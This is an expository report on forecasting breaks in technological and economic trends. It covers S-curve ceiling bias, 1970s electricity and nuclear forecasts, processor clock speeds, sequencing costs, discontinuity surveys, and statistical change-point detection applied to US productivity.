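At year 6 the highest and lowest values differ by about 6%, and even that difference overstates how much a forecaster could learn. Exponential growth of 38.6% a year, with no ceiling, gives 7.09 at year 6, almost the same as the curve with a ceiling of 100. By year 20 the exponential reaches 684, while the curve with the ceiling reaches 89. S-curves fitted to the length of tasks that AI models can complete have the same problem.

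Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect data may not reveal where growth will level off. They describe a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then slow down. Before that point, even infinitely many error-free measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000. A forecaster who assumes a logistic curve can in principle calculate the ceiling, but the result depends on that assumption.

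The first people to buy a new product are often enthusiasts, so early sales can be a poor guide to whether everyone else will want it. Early data are a similarly poor guide to the later course of one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemics, in which 10% of the population differs from the rest in immunity and incubation period.

### The record of S-curve forecasts

S-curves usually fit complete histories very well, which may be why people trust them as forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues list several failed forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, but wrongly predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Since then other forecasters have repeatedly announced an imminent world peak while production kept rising. A study published in July 2020 forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19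 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

In both cases the forecasters expected growth to end too soon. One technical reason, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020), is that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as their settings allow. The review therefore recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. It also cites the view that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint of the curve. The logistic curve in the wind hindcast by Jakhmola and colleagues came out too low, which is consistent with this bias.

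In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) used simulations, where the true ceiling is known, to measure the bias in fitted ceilings. Standard methods could still underestimate the ceiling when the data covered 30% of the curve, and the estimates varied widely. The estimated growth rates were approximately unbiased, so Wagenvoort used them to simulate how much the fit was likely to underestimate the ceiling, then corrected for it. For solar power and electric cars, the corrected curves showed continued growth.

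Wagenvoort also compiled 120 historical adoption curves and found that they are systematically asymmetric, unlike the logistic curve. A forecasting method based on their common shape produced well-calibrated ranges in hindcasts, but those ranges can be very wide. For solar power in 2050, the median forecast is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year and the 90% range is 13,000 to 470,000, which implies average growth of about 7% to 23% a year from the 2024 level. The method's ranges may still be too narrow for a young technology, because Wagenvoort kept only histories that covered a complete S-curve, which probably excludes many products that never took off.

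## Do persistence forecasts fail at sudden changes, and do causal models do better there?

A persistence forecast made before a break will miss it, because it uses only the series' past values. Causal models could do better in principle, but they also missed the break in most of the well-documented cases from energy and technology. Most exceptions are cases where the change was already law, on order or implied by physics, and even then forecasters often ignored the implication.

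A persistence forecast's error depends on when it is made. Suppose a quantity has grown 7% a year and growth then slows permanently to 2%. A constant-growth forecast made just before the change is 5% too high after one year, 27% after five and 61% after ten. A forecaster who extends the latest year's growth is right again a year after the change, but one who extends the average of the last ten years is still predicting growth of about 4.5% five years after it. Most forecasters of American electricity demand in the 1970s failed to predict the slowdown in growth and were then slow to accept it.

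### American electricity demand after 1973

US electricity demand grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the study *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*. In the early 1970s most utilities forecast demand by extending a trend line.

Until then that had worked very well. Stevens and Adams (1985), in *Interpreting Demand Elasticities*, cite an audit by William Ascher, who found median errors of 3.5% for five-year forecasts and 6% for ten-year forecasts from before the oil embargo of 1973. The choice of method made little difference. Incomes rose steadily and the real price of electricity fell steadily, so a model containing these causes gave much the same forecast as extending the past trend. Forecasts for energy in general were more often too low. Barnes (1992), in *OIES Review of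 Long Term Energy Demand*, recalls that actual growth kept overtaking the forecasts, so each new one was higher than the last.

The embargo and the oil price rise that followed ended this. The table compares forecasts of 1980 electricity generation, which was actually 2.29 trillion kilowatt-hours. The three baselines start from the 1974 figure of 1.87 trillion. The constant-increment forecast adds about 0.083 trillion a year, the average yearly increase from 1960 to 1972.

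| Forecast for 1980 | Trillion kWh | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 1.87 | 18% too low |
| Constant-increment | 2.37 | 3% too high |
| Constant-growth, 7.1% | 2.82 | 23% too high |
| Mount and colleagues, 1973 | 2.37 to 2.92 | 3% to 28% too high |
| Data Resources, 1975 | 2.52 | 10% too high |
| OECD, 1974 | 3.04 | 33% too high |
| Energy Research and Development Administration, 1975 | 3.07 | 34% too high |

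Stevens and Adams list ten forecasts from 1974 to 1976 that give a figure for 1980. All were too high, with a median error of 15%. Eight were more accurate than a constant-growth forecast, so the forecasters had learned something from the embargo, but none was as accurate as a constant-increment forecast. They can't fairly be blamed for not using constant increments, because constant percentage growth had fitted the previous decades much better and the advantage of constant increments was clear only in hindsight.

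The forecast by Mount and colleagues came from an econometric model, whose coefficients are estimated from data on past behaviour. Two of them, writing with Duane Chapman, had warned in *Science* in November 1972, almost a year before the embargo, that demand would grow much more slowly than the industry expected if electricity became more expensive. They had identified price as the route by which the embargo would affect demand, though they did not predict the embargo itself. The low end of their 1973 range was almost exactly right, but the high end was less accurate than a forecast of constant growth. A utility deciding whether to order a power station would have needed a good price forecast to know which end to believe.

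Nakamura (1983), in *Electric Load Forecasting*, writes that serious efforts to model the effects of price, income and weather began in the late 1960s and that the embargo accelerated them. Forecasts were still too high with more elaborate models. The 1974 to 1976 forecasts for 1985 were 33% to 74% above the actual 1984 level.

Stevens and Adams found that the models' coefficients had also shifted. In New England, data from 1970–75 implied that a 10% rise in price would eventually cut household demand by about 10%, but data from 1976–81 implied a cut of less than 5%. They suggest that people had grown used to their appliances and would not give them up. This shift cannot explain why forecasts were too high, though, because a weaker response to rising prices leaves demand higher than expected. Errors in the models' inputs are a more likely cause. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical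 report on the industry's projections from 1974 to 1983, points to an unexpected economic slowdown and to high electricity prices that lasted longer than forecasters expected, although it also allows that they underestimated the response to price.

The industry adjusted slowly after the break. Each year utilities forecast growth over the next ten years. Their forecast fell from 5.7% a year in 1977 to 4.0% in 1980, 3.0% in 1982 and about 2% from 1985 onwards, according to figures reproduced by NREL, the American renewable energy laboratory. In 1977, four years after the embargo, utilities still expected more than twice the growth that the country had from 1973 to 1982. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) takes its name from the fan shape the projections form when plotted together.

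The delay was expensive. Utilities kept finishing power stations they had begun when they expected faster growth, so their reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a peak of about 37%. In France, an official report of 1973 forecast electricity consumption of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but the actual figure was 430, according to Global Chance, a French association of energy experts. The state utility EDF cancelled no reactor orders, and France ended up with lasting overcapacity.

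A forecast can also look accurate for decades before failing. In the 1950s the United Nations projected that world electricity demand would grow by more than 7% a year until 1975 and by about 5.5% a year from then until 2000. The projection was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000 (BNN Bloomberg, 2021).

### Nuclear capacity

Nuclear power was harder to forecast because capacity was growing very quickly from a small base. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* lists successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 GW. Later forecasts rose to 95 GW in 1966 and 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW in 1974. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest.

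Simple baselines give a mixed result. In Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, installed capacity is 18.9 GW at the end of 1973 and 28.4 GW a year later, an increase of 9.5 GW or 50%. Forecasts for 1980 from the end of 1974 would have been these:

| Forecast | GW in 1980 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 28 | 24 too low |
| Constant-increment | 85 | 33 too high |
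| US Atomic Energy Commission | 85 to 112 | 33 to 60 too high |
| Constant-growth, 50% | 327 | 275 too high |

The Commission's engineers knew that 50% growth could not last, which made their forecast much better than one that assumed constant growth. But even the low end of their range only matched the constant-increment forecast.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forecast 3,600 GW as the most likely world nuclear capacity in 2000. The world had only 372 GW in July 2007, according to the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007). Repeating the average yearly addition of 1970–75 would have given about 450 GW for 2000, while extending the growth rate of those years would have given more than 180,000 GW.

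The causal reasoning behind the high forecasts was sensible but incomplete. When the price of oil quadrupled, Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 16 for fuel oil, and that the savings would repay a reactor's higher construction cost within three or four years. They also discussed high interest rates, accidents and public opposition, and kept their forecast well below what cost alone would justify. But the oil shock also slowed the growth of electricity demand, and utilities that needed fewer power stations cancelled reactors. By the early 1980s, American utilities had cancelled about 110 GW of the 246 GW of nuclear capacity they had ordered.

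Rising construction costs and falling orders were also warning signs. The average reported construction cost of new American reactors rose from $138 per kilowatt in 1970 to $362 in 1974, although Montgomery and Quirk caution that the early figures understate true costs. Orders net of cancellations fell from 32 reactors in 1973 to 22 in 1974 and minus 2 in 1975. Montgomery and Quirk still left open whether orders would recover, and declined to make a forecast because earlier ones had been so poor. A chart in the IAEA Bulletin (1989) shows that the IAEA kept lowering its projections through the 1980s.

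### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. The clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose an average of 53% a year, from 66 megahertz at the end of 1993 to 2 gigahertz (GHz) at the end of 2001. It reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, just after Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version, and then stopped rising. In 2010, Intel's fastest desktop chips had a standard speed of about 3.6 GHz.

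The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap, in which engineers set out what future chips would need, gave 11.5 GHz for 2010. Forecasts for 2010 from the end of 2001 compare as follows:

| Forecast | GHz in 2010 | Compared with 3.6 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| No-change | 2.0 | 1.8 times too low |
| Constant-increment (0.5 a year) | 6.5 | 1.8 times too high |
| Industry roadmap | 11.5 | 3.2 times too high |
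| Constant-growth, 53% | 93 | 26 times too high |

Engineers understood the cause of the break in advance. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. When manufacturers made transistors 1.4 times smaller, C and V could each fall by a factor of 1.4 while f rose by the same factor. Power per transistor then halved and twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the chip ran no hotter. But a transistor leaks current if its voltage is too low. If the voltage has to stay the same while f keeps rising, power per transistor no longer falls, and each such shrink doubles the heat per unit area.

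Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned in a conference speech in February 2001 that, on current trends, the power density of processors would match that of a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. Yet the following year he also said that Intel was on track for 30 GHz by 2010. He had identified the constraint correctly, but presumably expected engineers to find a way round it, as they had before. Once clock speeds had levelled off, a no-change forecast worked very well. The figure of 3.8 GHz at the end of 2004 was within 6% of the actual 2010 figure.

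### DNA sequencing costs

Sequencing costs broke from their trend in the opposite direction, falling faster than before. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, an average of 35% a year. Sequencing centres then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and by October 2011 the cost was about $7,700. Extending the earlier trend would have given $1.3 million, nearly 170 times the actual cost.

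A forecaster who adapted quickly could make the opposite error. The cost fell by 73% in the year to October 2011. Four more years at that pace would have brought it to $39, but in October 2015 it was still about $1,200.

In 2004 the institute began funding new sequencing methods, with public targets of $100,000 per genome in five years and $1,000 in ten. The trend since 2001 implied about $1.3 million for 2009 and $91,000 for 2014. The institute's figures for the actual cost were about $70,000 and $5,700, so both targets were much closer to it than the trend was. The people who set the targets knew which methods were in development, information that no cost series contained. But a target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because agencies set many ambitious targets and people tend to remember the ones that came roughly true.

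### How often do technological trends jump?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has made the broadest attempt to count such events. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate:

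size = (new value − last value) / (past progress per year) − years since last value

Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and has now reached 800. It has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years. The survey includes jumps of at least 10 years, and those of at least 100 years are classed as large. A jump is "robust" if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new value lay well outside it.

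| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, at least 100 years | 14 | 12 |

The 14 large, robust jumps described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the Pyramid of Djoser. Several technologies considered revolutionary, including penicillin and the image-recognition system AlexNet, produced no jump of even ten years in the measures examined.

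On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. If that rate applied to a trend today, the chance of one in the next decade would be about 1%. But the survey also reports that 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. For a series with one new data point a year, that gives

1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 = 13%

over a decade. The two figures differ so much because some of the trends go back thousands of years with very few data points. A range of 1% to 13% is about as precise as the survey allows.

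Even this range probably overstates how often an ordinary trend jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They started from around ninety suggestions, many of them replies to questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). The counts also depend on which past trend they extended. For example, the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits the earlier data better.

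The survey counts only sudden improvements, which is the larger limitation for someone extending a growth rate. It would exclude the halt in clock speeds and the slowdown in electricity demand. It would probably also exclude the sequencing break. Sequencing was about 12 years ahead of its old trend by October 2011, but it gained that lead in quarterly steps of about two years' progress, each below the survey's ten-year threshold.

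Slope changes like these appear in the survey's histories. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The growth of airspeed records, land speed records and book production also changed markedly. The survey was not designed to count such changes, so it gives no frequency for them. The best evidence on how common they are is still Farmer and Lafond's cost hindcasts, which indirectly suggest that they are uncommon.

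### The COVID-19 forecasts

A model can forecast a single historical break correctly by luck, but the pandemic tested dozens of models on the same turning points. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and compared them with a no-change baseline. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models of COVID-19 deaths. Two-thirds were more accurate than the baseline, and a combination of all eligible forecasts was the most consistently accurate.

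Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline overall, but they generally did worst when cases were rising or falling fast. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. Deaths were probably easier to forecast because they follow infections by several weeks, so modellers could use case counts as an early signal. They had no equally good signal for cases.

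### When causal knowledge has helped

Knowing about an announced policy improves a forecast most when the policy's effect can be calculated almost directly. On 1 April 2014 Japan raised its consumption tax from 5% to 8%, which increases the price of a taxed item by 1.08 / 1.05 − 1, or 2.9%. About 70% of consumer spending was taxable, so the rise would add roughly 2 percentage points to inflation. Inflation excluding fresh food had been 0.8% in the previous fiscal year, so a no-change forecast would have been 0.8%. The Bank of Japan forecast 3.3%, and the outcome was 2.8%. Adding the 2 points to the no-change forecast would have given exactly the right figure, so the tax calculation was the only causal knowledge needed.

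In November 1973 President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to end American oil imports by 1980. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey write in *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002) that the accompanying graph of future oil use had little or no analytical basis. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973, so a forecaster who predicted a break in the trend because of the announced goal would have done worse than one who ignored it.

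Physical and accounting limits can also rule out a forecast. At the end of 1974, American utilities had 28 GW of nuclear capacity and 141 reactors at some stage of licensing, construction or testing, with an average size of about 1 GW. Finishing every one would have brought the total to about 170 GW, yet the Atomic Energy Commission forecast at least 231 GW for 1985. Power stations took ten years or more to build, so some 60 reactors that had not yet entered licensing would have had to be finished in record time. Actual capacity in 1985 was about 80 GW. A forecaster who counted reactors could not have predicted the cancellations, but would have avoided a large part of the error.

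Physics made one of the jumps in the AI Impacts survey foreseeable, as Grace points out. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range determines its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the minimum average speed over the ground is

√(g × distance / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this is 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the survey's record for carrying a military payload across the ocean managed 288 knots. Anyone who expected rockets to reach intercontinental range could therefore have predicted an enormous jump in speed, although Grace is arguing with hindsight and does not cite a forecast from the time.

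A supposed physical limit can also mislead. Physicists understood the BCS theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 kelvin. Unlike the missile calculation, which relies on the laws of motion, the temperature limit came from a theory of how particular materials behave, and that theory did not cover the new ceramics. The extrapolated trend failed too, but a physicist who trusted the limit would have been even more surprised.

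Forecasts based on strong long-run relations have a similarly uneven record. Purchasing power parity helps forecast exchange rates over several years. In the mid-1970s, the Institute for Energy Analysis projected that American energy use would grow much more slowly than most analyses assumed, partly because of slower population growth, higher prices and greater efficiency. Its "high" scenario for 2000 was about 27% above the actual figure, while extending growth of 4% a year from 1975 would have given almost twice that figure. Craig and colleagues found that nearly every forecast they reviewed from the 1970s was too high, except a scenario by Amory Lovins, who argued for using energy more efficiently.

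A relation that had seemed dependable misled electricity planners. In the 1960s, electricity use grew about twice as fast as the American economy, but in the 1970s the two grew at about the same rate. If the economy grows 3% a year, electricity use rises 79% in ten years at the first ratio and 34% at the second. Some forecasters in the early 1980s still regarded the lower ratio as an anomaly and expected electricity use to outpace the economy again.

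## How soon can a change of trend be detected?

The time needed to detect a change of trend depends mainly on how large the change is relative to the noise in the data. For a technology that doubles every few months, detection can take less than a year. When American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, official and professional forecasters took about four years to make most of their upward revision. They were about as slow to recognise the slowdown that began around 2004.

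### False alarms and delay

Any rule for declaring a break in trend will sometimes give a false alarm because of noise. A stricter rule gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real break.

Suppose a measure's doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, as may have happened with the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Readings arrive every 2 months with a typical error of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The measure used to gain 2/7 of a doubling between readings and now gains 2/4, so each reading is on average 0.214 of a doubling further above the old trend than the last.

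The simplest rule uses only the latest reading. A forecaster who declares a break when a reading is at least two standard errors above the trend (here, one doubling) will typically do so at the fifth reading, 10 months after the change. If nothing had changed, random error would still cause a false alarm about once in 44 readings, or every 7 years. With a threshold of three standard errors, false alarms come about once in 120 years, but the typical wait is 14 months.

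It is more efficient to use every reading since the break. If the forecaster knows the old trend and the date of the break, the estimated extra growth divided by its standard error is on average

signal = (d / s) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²)

where d is the extra growth per reading (0.214), s is the typical error (0.5) and n is the number of readings since the break. The signal averages 1.6 after three readings, 2.3 after four and 3.2 after five. A two-standard-error signal therefore takes 4 readings, or 8 months.

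Forecasters rarely know the date of a break in advance. Testing many possible dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break, so the threshold has to be higher. At three standard errors, detection takes 5 readings, or 10 months. These delays are typical, but noise can lengthen them. Even with a known date, the signal is still below two standard errors at the fourth reading about 36% of the time.

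Noisier readings lengthen the delay, though less than proportionally:

| Typical error of a reading | Known date, two standard errors | Unknown date, three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half a doubling | 8 months | 10 months |
| One doubling | 12 months | 16 months |
| Two doublings | 20 months | 26 months |

The calculation assumes that each error is a measurement error that does not carry over to the next reading. In the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, shocks have lasting effects. If such shocks are half a doubling per reading, the signal is only (d / s) × √n. It then takes 22 readings, or 44 months, to reach two standard errors, and 49 readings, or more than eight years, to reach three. A forecaster who mistakes lasting shocks for measurement errors will announce far too many breaks in trend.

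### CUSUM, break tests and Bayesian detection

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up errors that point in the same direction, even if each is too small to mean much alone. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for quality control in factories. After each reading, the forecaster calculates

z = (reading − old trend) / typical error

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + z − k)

and declares a break when the sum reaches a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up. With k at 0.5 and readings exactly on the new trend, the sum in the example goes 0, 0.36, 1.14, 2.36, 4.00. If h is 4, the alarm comes at the fifth reading. That is as fast as the single-reading rule with a threshold of two standard errors, but false alarms come about every 56 years instead of every 7. Raising h to 5 lengthens the delay to 12 months and the time between false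 alarms to about 155 years.

Besides raising an alarm, CUSUM gives a rough date for the break, which is the last time the sum was zero. The method assumes the forecaster knows the old trend and the typical error, and that the errors are independent. If high readings tend to follow high readings, false alarms become much more common.

A test for a break at an unknown date is applied to a whole history at once. In the version econometrician Donald Andrews published in 1993, the analyst estimates average growth before and after each possible date, measures the difference in standard errors, and keeps the largest difference. Noise alone pushes that largest difference above about three standard errors 5% of the time. The equivalent threshold for a single date chosen in advance is about two standard errors.

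Analysts usually don't test for a break in the first or last 15% of the data, because one of the two averages would rest on too few readings. With ten years of readings taken every two months, this means they can't detect a break in the last 18 months. Repeating the test after each new reading also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. The test is therefore better for studying past changes than for monitoring a current trend.

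Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks in 1998. Their method finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, tests how many breaks the data support, and gives a range of uncertainty for each date. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald 2014) applied it to American output per hour since 1973. The estimated start of the 1990s acceleration was the third quarter of 1995 when Fernald measured output by adding up incomes, but the second quarter of 1997 when he added up spending. The estimated start of the later slowdown was early 2006 using incomes and late 2003 using spending. In principle the two measures should give the same total, so even with hindsight the dates are uncertain by about two years.

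A long data series is not always enough to tell whether a break happened. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) tested for a single break in the growth of output per hour in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2003. The p-value was about 10%, meaning that noise alone would give a result at least this strong about one time in ten. When they included farms, the p-value was about 1%. A single-break test is weak here because growth fell in the 1970s and rose again in the 1990s, so the two changes partly cancel.

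Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no alarm. The forecaster keeps a list of possible dates for the latest break, including the possibility that there has been none. After each reading, the forecaster

1. multiplies the probability of each entry by how likely that entry made the new reading;
2. adds an entry for a break that has only just happened;
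3. rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

To estimate the probability that a trend has broken, a forecaster has to assume how often breaks happen and what the series might do after one. Suppose breaks come every five years on average and the only possible new doubling time is 4 months. If the readings are exactly on the new trend, the probability of a break is 22% after 6 months, 55% after 8 and 92% after 10. A forecaster who expects a break every 20 years would reach 22% after 8 months and 72% after 10. Two careful people can therefore disagree about the same data for several months, and the historical record of technological jumps is too vague to determine whose starting assumption was better.

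### American productivity since the 1970s

Output per hour in American businesses grew by nearly 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and then by about 3% again. Fernald attributes the acceleration after 1995 to computers, communications equipment, software and the internet, so it is a good test of how quickly forecasters notice the effects of a technological transition.

Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth that three American sources published early each year. The sources are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, for which the table gives the average answer:

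| Published early in | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Economists usually date the acceleration to the end of 1995. More than a year later, all three estimates were the same as in 1995 or slightly lower. The CBO began to raise its estimate in 1998, but the other two hardly changed until 2000. The slowdown of the 1970s took even longer to recognize. The CEA's estimate was 2.8% in 1971, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and it did not reach 1.5% until 1979, about six years after the break.

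These delays could occur without carelessness. Edge and colleagues note that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth is about as large as the shifts in trend. After n yearly readings, a shift is therefore about √n standard errors in size, so it takes about 4 years to reach two standard errors and 9 to reach three.

They also found that a very simple rule tracks the published estimates closely:

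new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If growth changes permanently and there is no noise, this rule takes nearly six years to cover half the change. It is the best rule when the trend drifts a little every year, but it is slow after a sudden jump. A higher weight would adapt faster but also react more to noise. The right weight is hard to determine from the data. For one published estimate, the 90% range included zero, which would mean never updating. Edge and colleagues could reproduce the forecasters' revisions only by using the figures available at the time, because statisticians later revised the data heavily.

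Better methods might have shortened the delay. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) uses a model that switches between a high-growth regime of 2.9% a year and a low-growth one of 1.3%. Alongside productivity, the model tracks workers' real pay and consumer spending per hour of work, because growth theory implies that all three follow the same long-run trend. Using only the data available each August, it began to detect the acceleration in 1998 and put its probability near 100% by 1999. It dated the shift to 1997, so the delay was under two years.

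That result is a hindcast by economists who already knew about the acceleration. The model did much worse on the slowdown after 2004, which they did not know about in advance. In 2005, weak growth in pay led the model to signal a return to low growth, which turned out to be correct. But the signal faded after statisticians revised pay upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong.

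*The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reports that in August 2007, after another data revision, the model suddenly gave a high probability that low growth had begun in 2004. A strong recovery in 2009 made the signal less clear, and by June 2011 the probability of low growth was only about 40%. Revised data raised it to about 90% two months later. The first lasting signal thus came about three years after the break and was later nearly reversed. Fernald cites a later version of the model in which the probability of low growth was close to 100% by early 2005, but that estimate depends on revised data that were not available in 2005.

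Professional forecasters reacted at a similar speed. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years was 2.50% in early 2005 and 2.44% a year later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2006). It was 2.00% in early 2008 and 1.90% in early 2009, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). Most of the revision came before the worst of the financial crisis, but about four years after the slowdown began.

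The recession that followed delayed recognition of the slowdown because it was a sensible causal explanation for weak growth. Productivity often falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so the CBO expected a rebound, according to Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report*. When none came, the CBO cut its projections again. By then, its estimate of what the economy could produce in 2017 was about 9% below the one it had made in 2007, and about half of the cut reflected trends that had begun before the recession.

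Researchers still disagree to some extent about which breaks were real. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) infers long-run growth from several economic series, including data on the behaviour of households and firms. It finds that long-run growth halved, most likely in the early 1970s, and that people adjusted their beliefs only in the 2000s. If that is right, people took about thirty years to recognise the slowdown.

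The trend may now be changing again. At the end of 2019, a regime-switching model in the San Francisco Fed's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* put the chance that growth was still in the low regime at 75%, down from nearly 100%. The median ten-year forecast rose from 1.60% in early 2025 to 1.80% in early 2026, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters*.

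### How much old data to keep

A forecaster who suspects a break still has to publish a number before any test is conclusive. Averaging growth over a long window reduces noise but mixes in years from before the break. A short window avoids the old data but gives a noisy average. For a window that reaches back past the break, the expected squared error in estimating current growth is

(shift × share of old years in the window)² + noise² / years in the window

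Take round numbers close to the productivity case. Growth had averaged 1.5% for twenty years and may have risen to 3% four years ago, and the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The typical errors, in percentage points, are these:

| Estimate of current growth | If growth rose four years ago | If growth never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 years | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Last 4 years | 0.75 | 0.75 |
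| Last 10 years | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| All 24 years | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of the 4-year and 24-year estimates | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The four-year window has a smaller expected squared error than the full history if the chance of a break is above 30%. Waiting until a break is nearly certain before dropping the old data is therefore a mistake, at least when errors in both directions are equally bad. For someone who is unsure, averaging the short and long estimates is better still, because it is almost as accurate as the four-year window if there was a break and much more accurate if there was not. The forecast corrections described earlier, such as adding a model's recent error, also adapt to a break without a test for one.

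Published long-run forecasts seem to behave more like the long window. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) examined economic growth forecasts for 38 countries. In 2010 forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2020, and by 2018 they had gradually lowered their long-term forecast to 2.5%. Forecasts made ten years ahead were too high for every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Ageing populations, weak investment and productivity all contributed to the slowdown, so this is not a clean test of how quickly forecasters notice technological change.

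### Leading indicators and tipping points

A leading indicator can shorten the delay if it changes before the main series. Pay and consumer spending might do this for productivity, but only if workers and households notice the new trend before statisticians can. If their beliefs took decades to adjust, as *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* suggests, their spending could not have given an early warning. Bond markets gave little early warning in the 1990s either. In the model that Edge and colleagues use, long-term interest rates rise at once if everyone recognises that growth has accelerated, but actual rates rose only gradually.

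An indicator that worked before one break may fail before the next. Rossi cites research on the recession of 2007–2009, where the predictors that would have been useful were different from the ones that work in normal times. To choose the right ones, a forecaster would have had to know which kind of period was coming.

Because breaks are rare, even a good indicator gives mostly false warnings. American productivity had about three breaks in sixty years, or a break in about 5% of years. If an indicator gave a warning before 80% of breaks and in 10% of ordinary years, only about 30% of its warnings would be followed by a break.

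Some researchers have proposed a more general signal called critical slowing down, which doesn't require knowing what will cause the change. It applies to systems that return to an equilibrium after a disturbance. As some of these systems approach a tipping point, the pull back towards equilibrium weakens and they recover more slowly. If a share r of each disturbance remains one period later, then

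variance of the series = variance of the shocks / (1 − r²)

When r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the time to recover halfway increases from 1 period to 6.6, and the variance roughly quadruples. An analyst therefore removes any slow trend from the data, calculates r and the variance over a moving window, and looks for a rise in both.

The signal has worked in at least one large experiment. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to one lake and left a second alone for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* reports warning signs in the first lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

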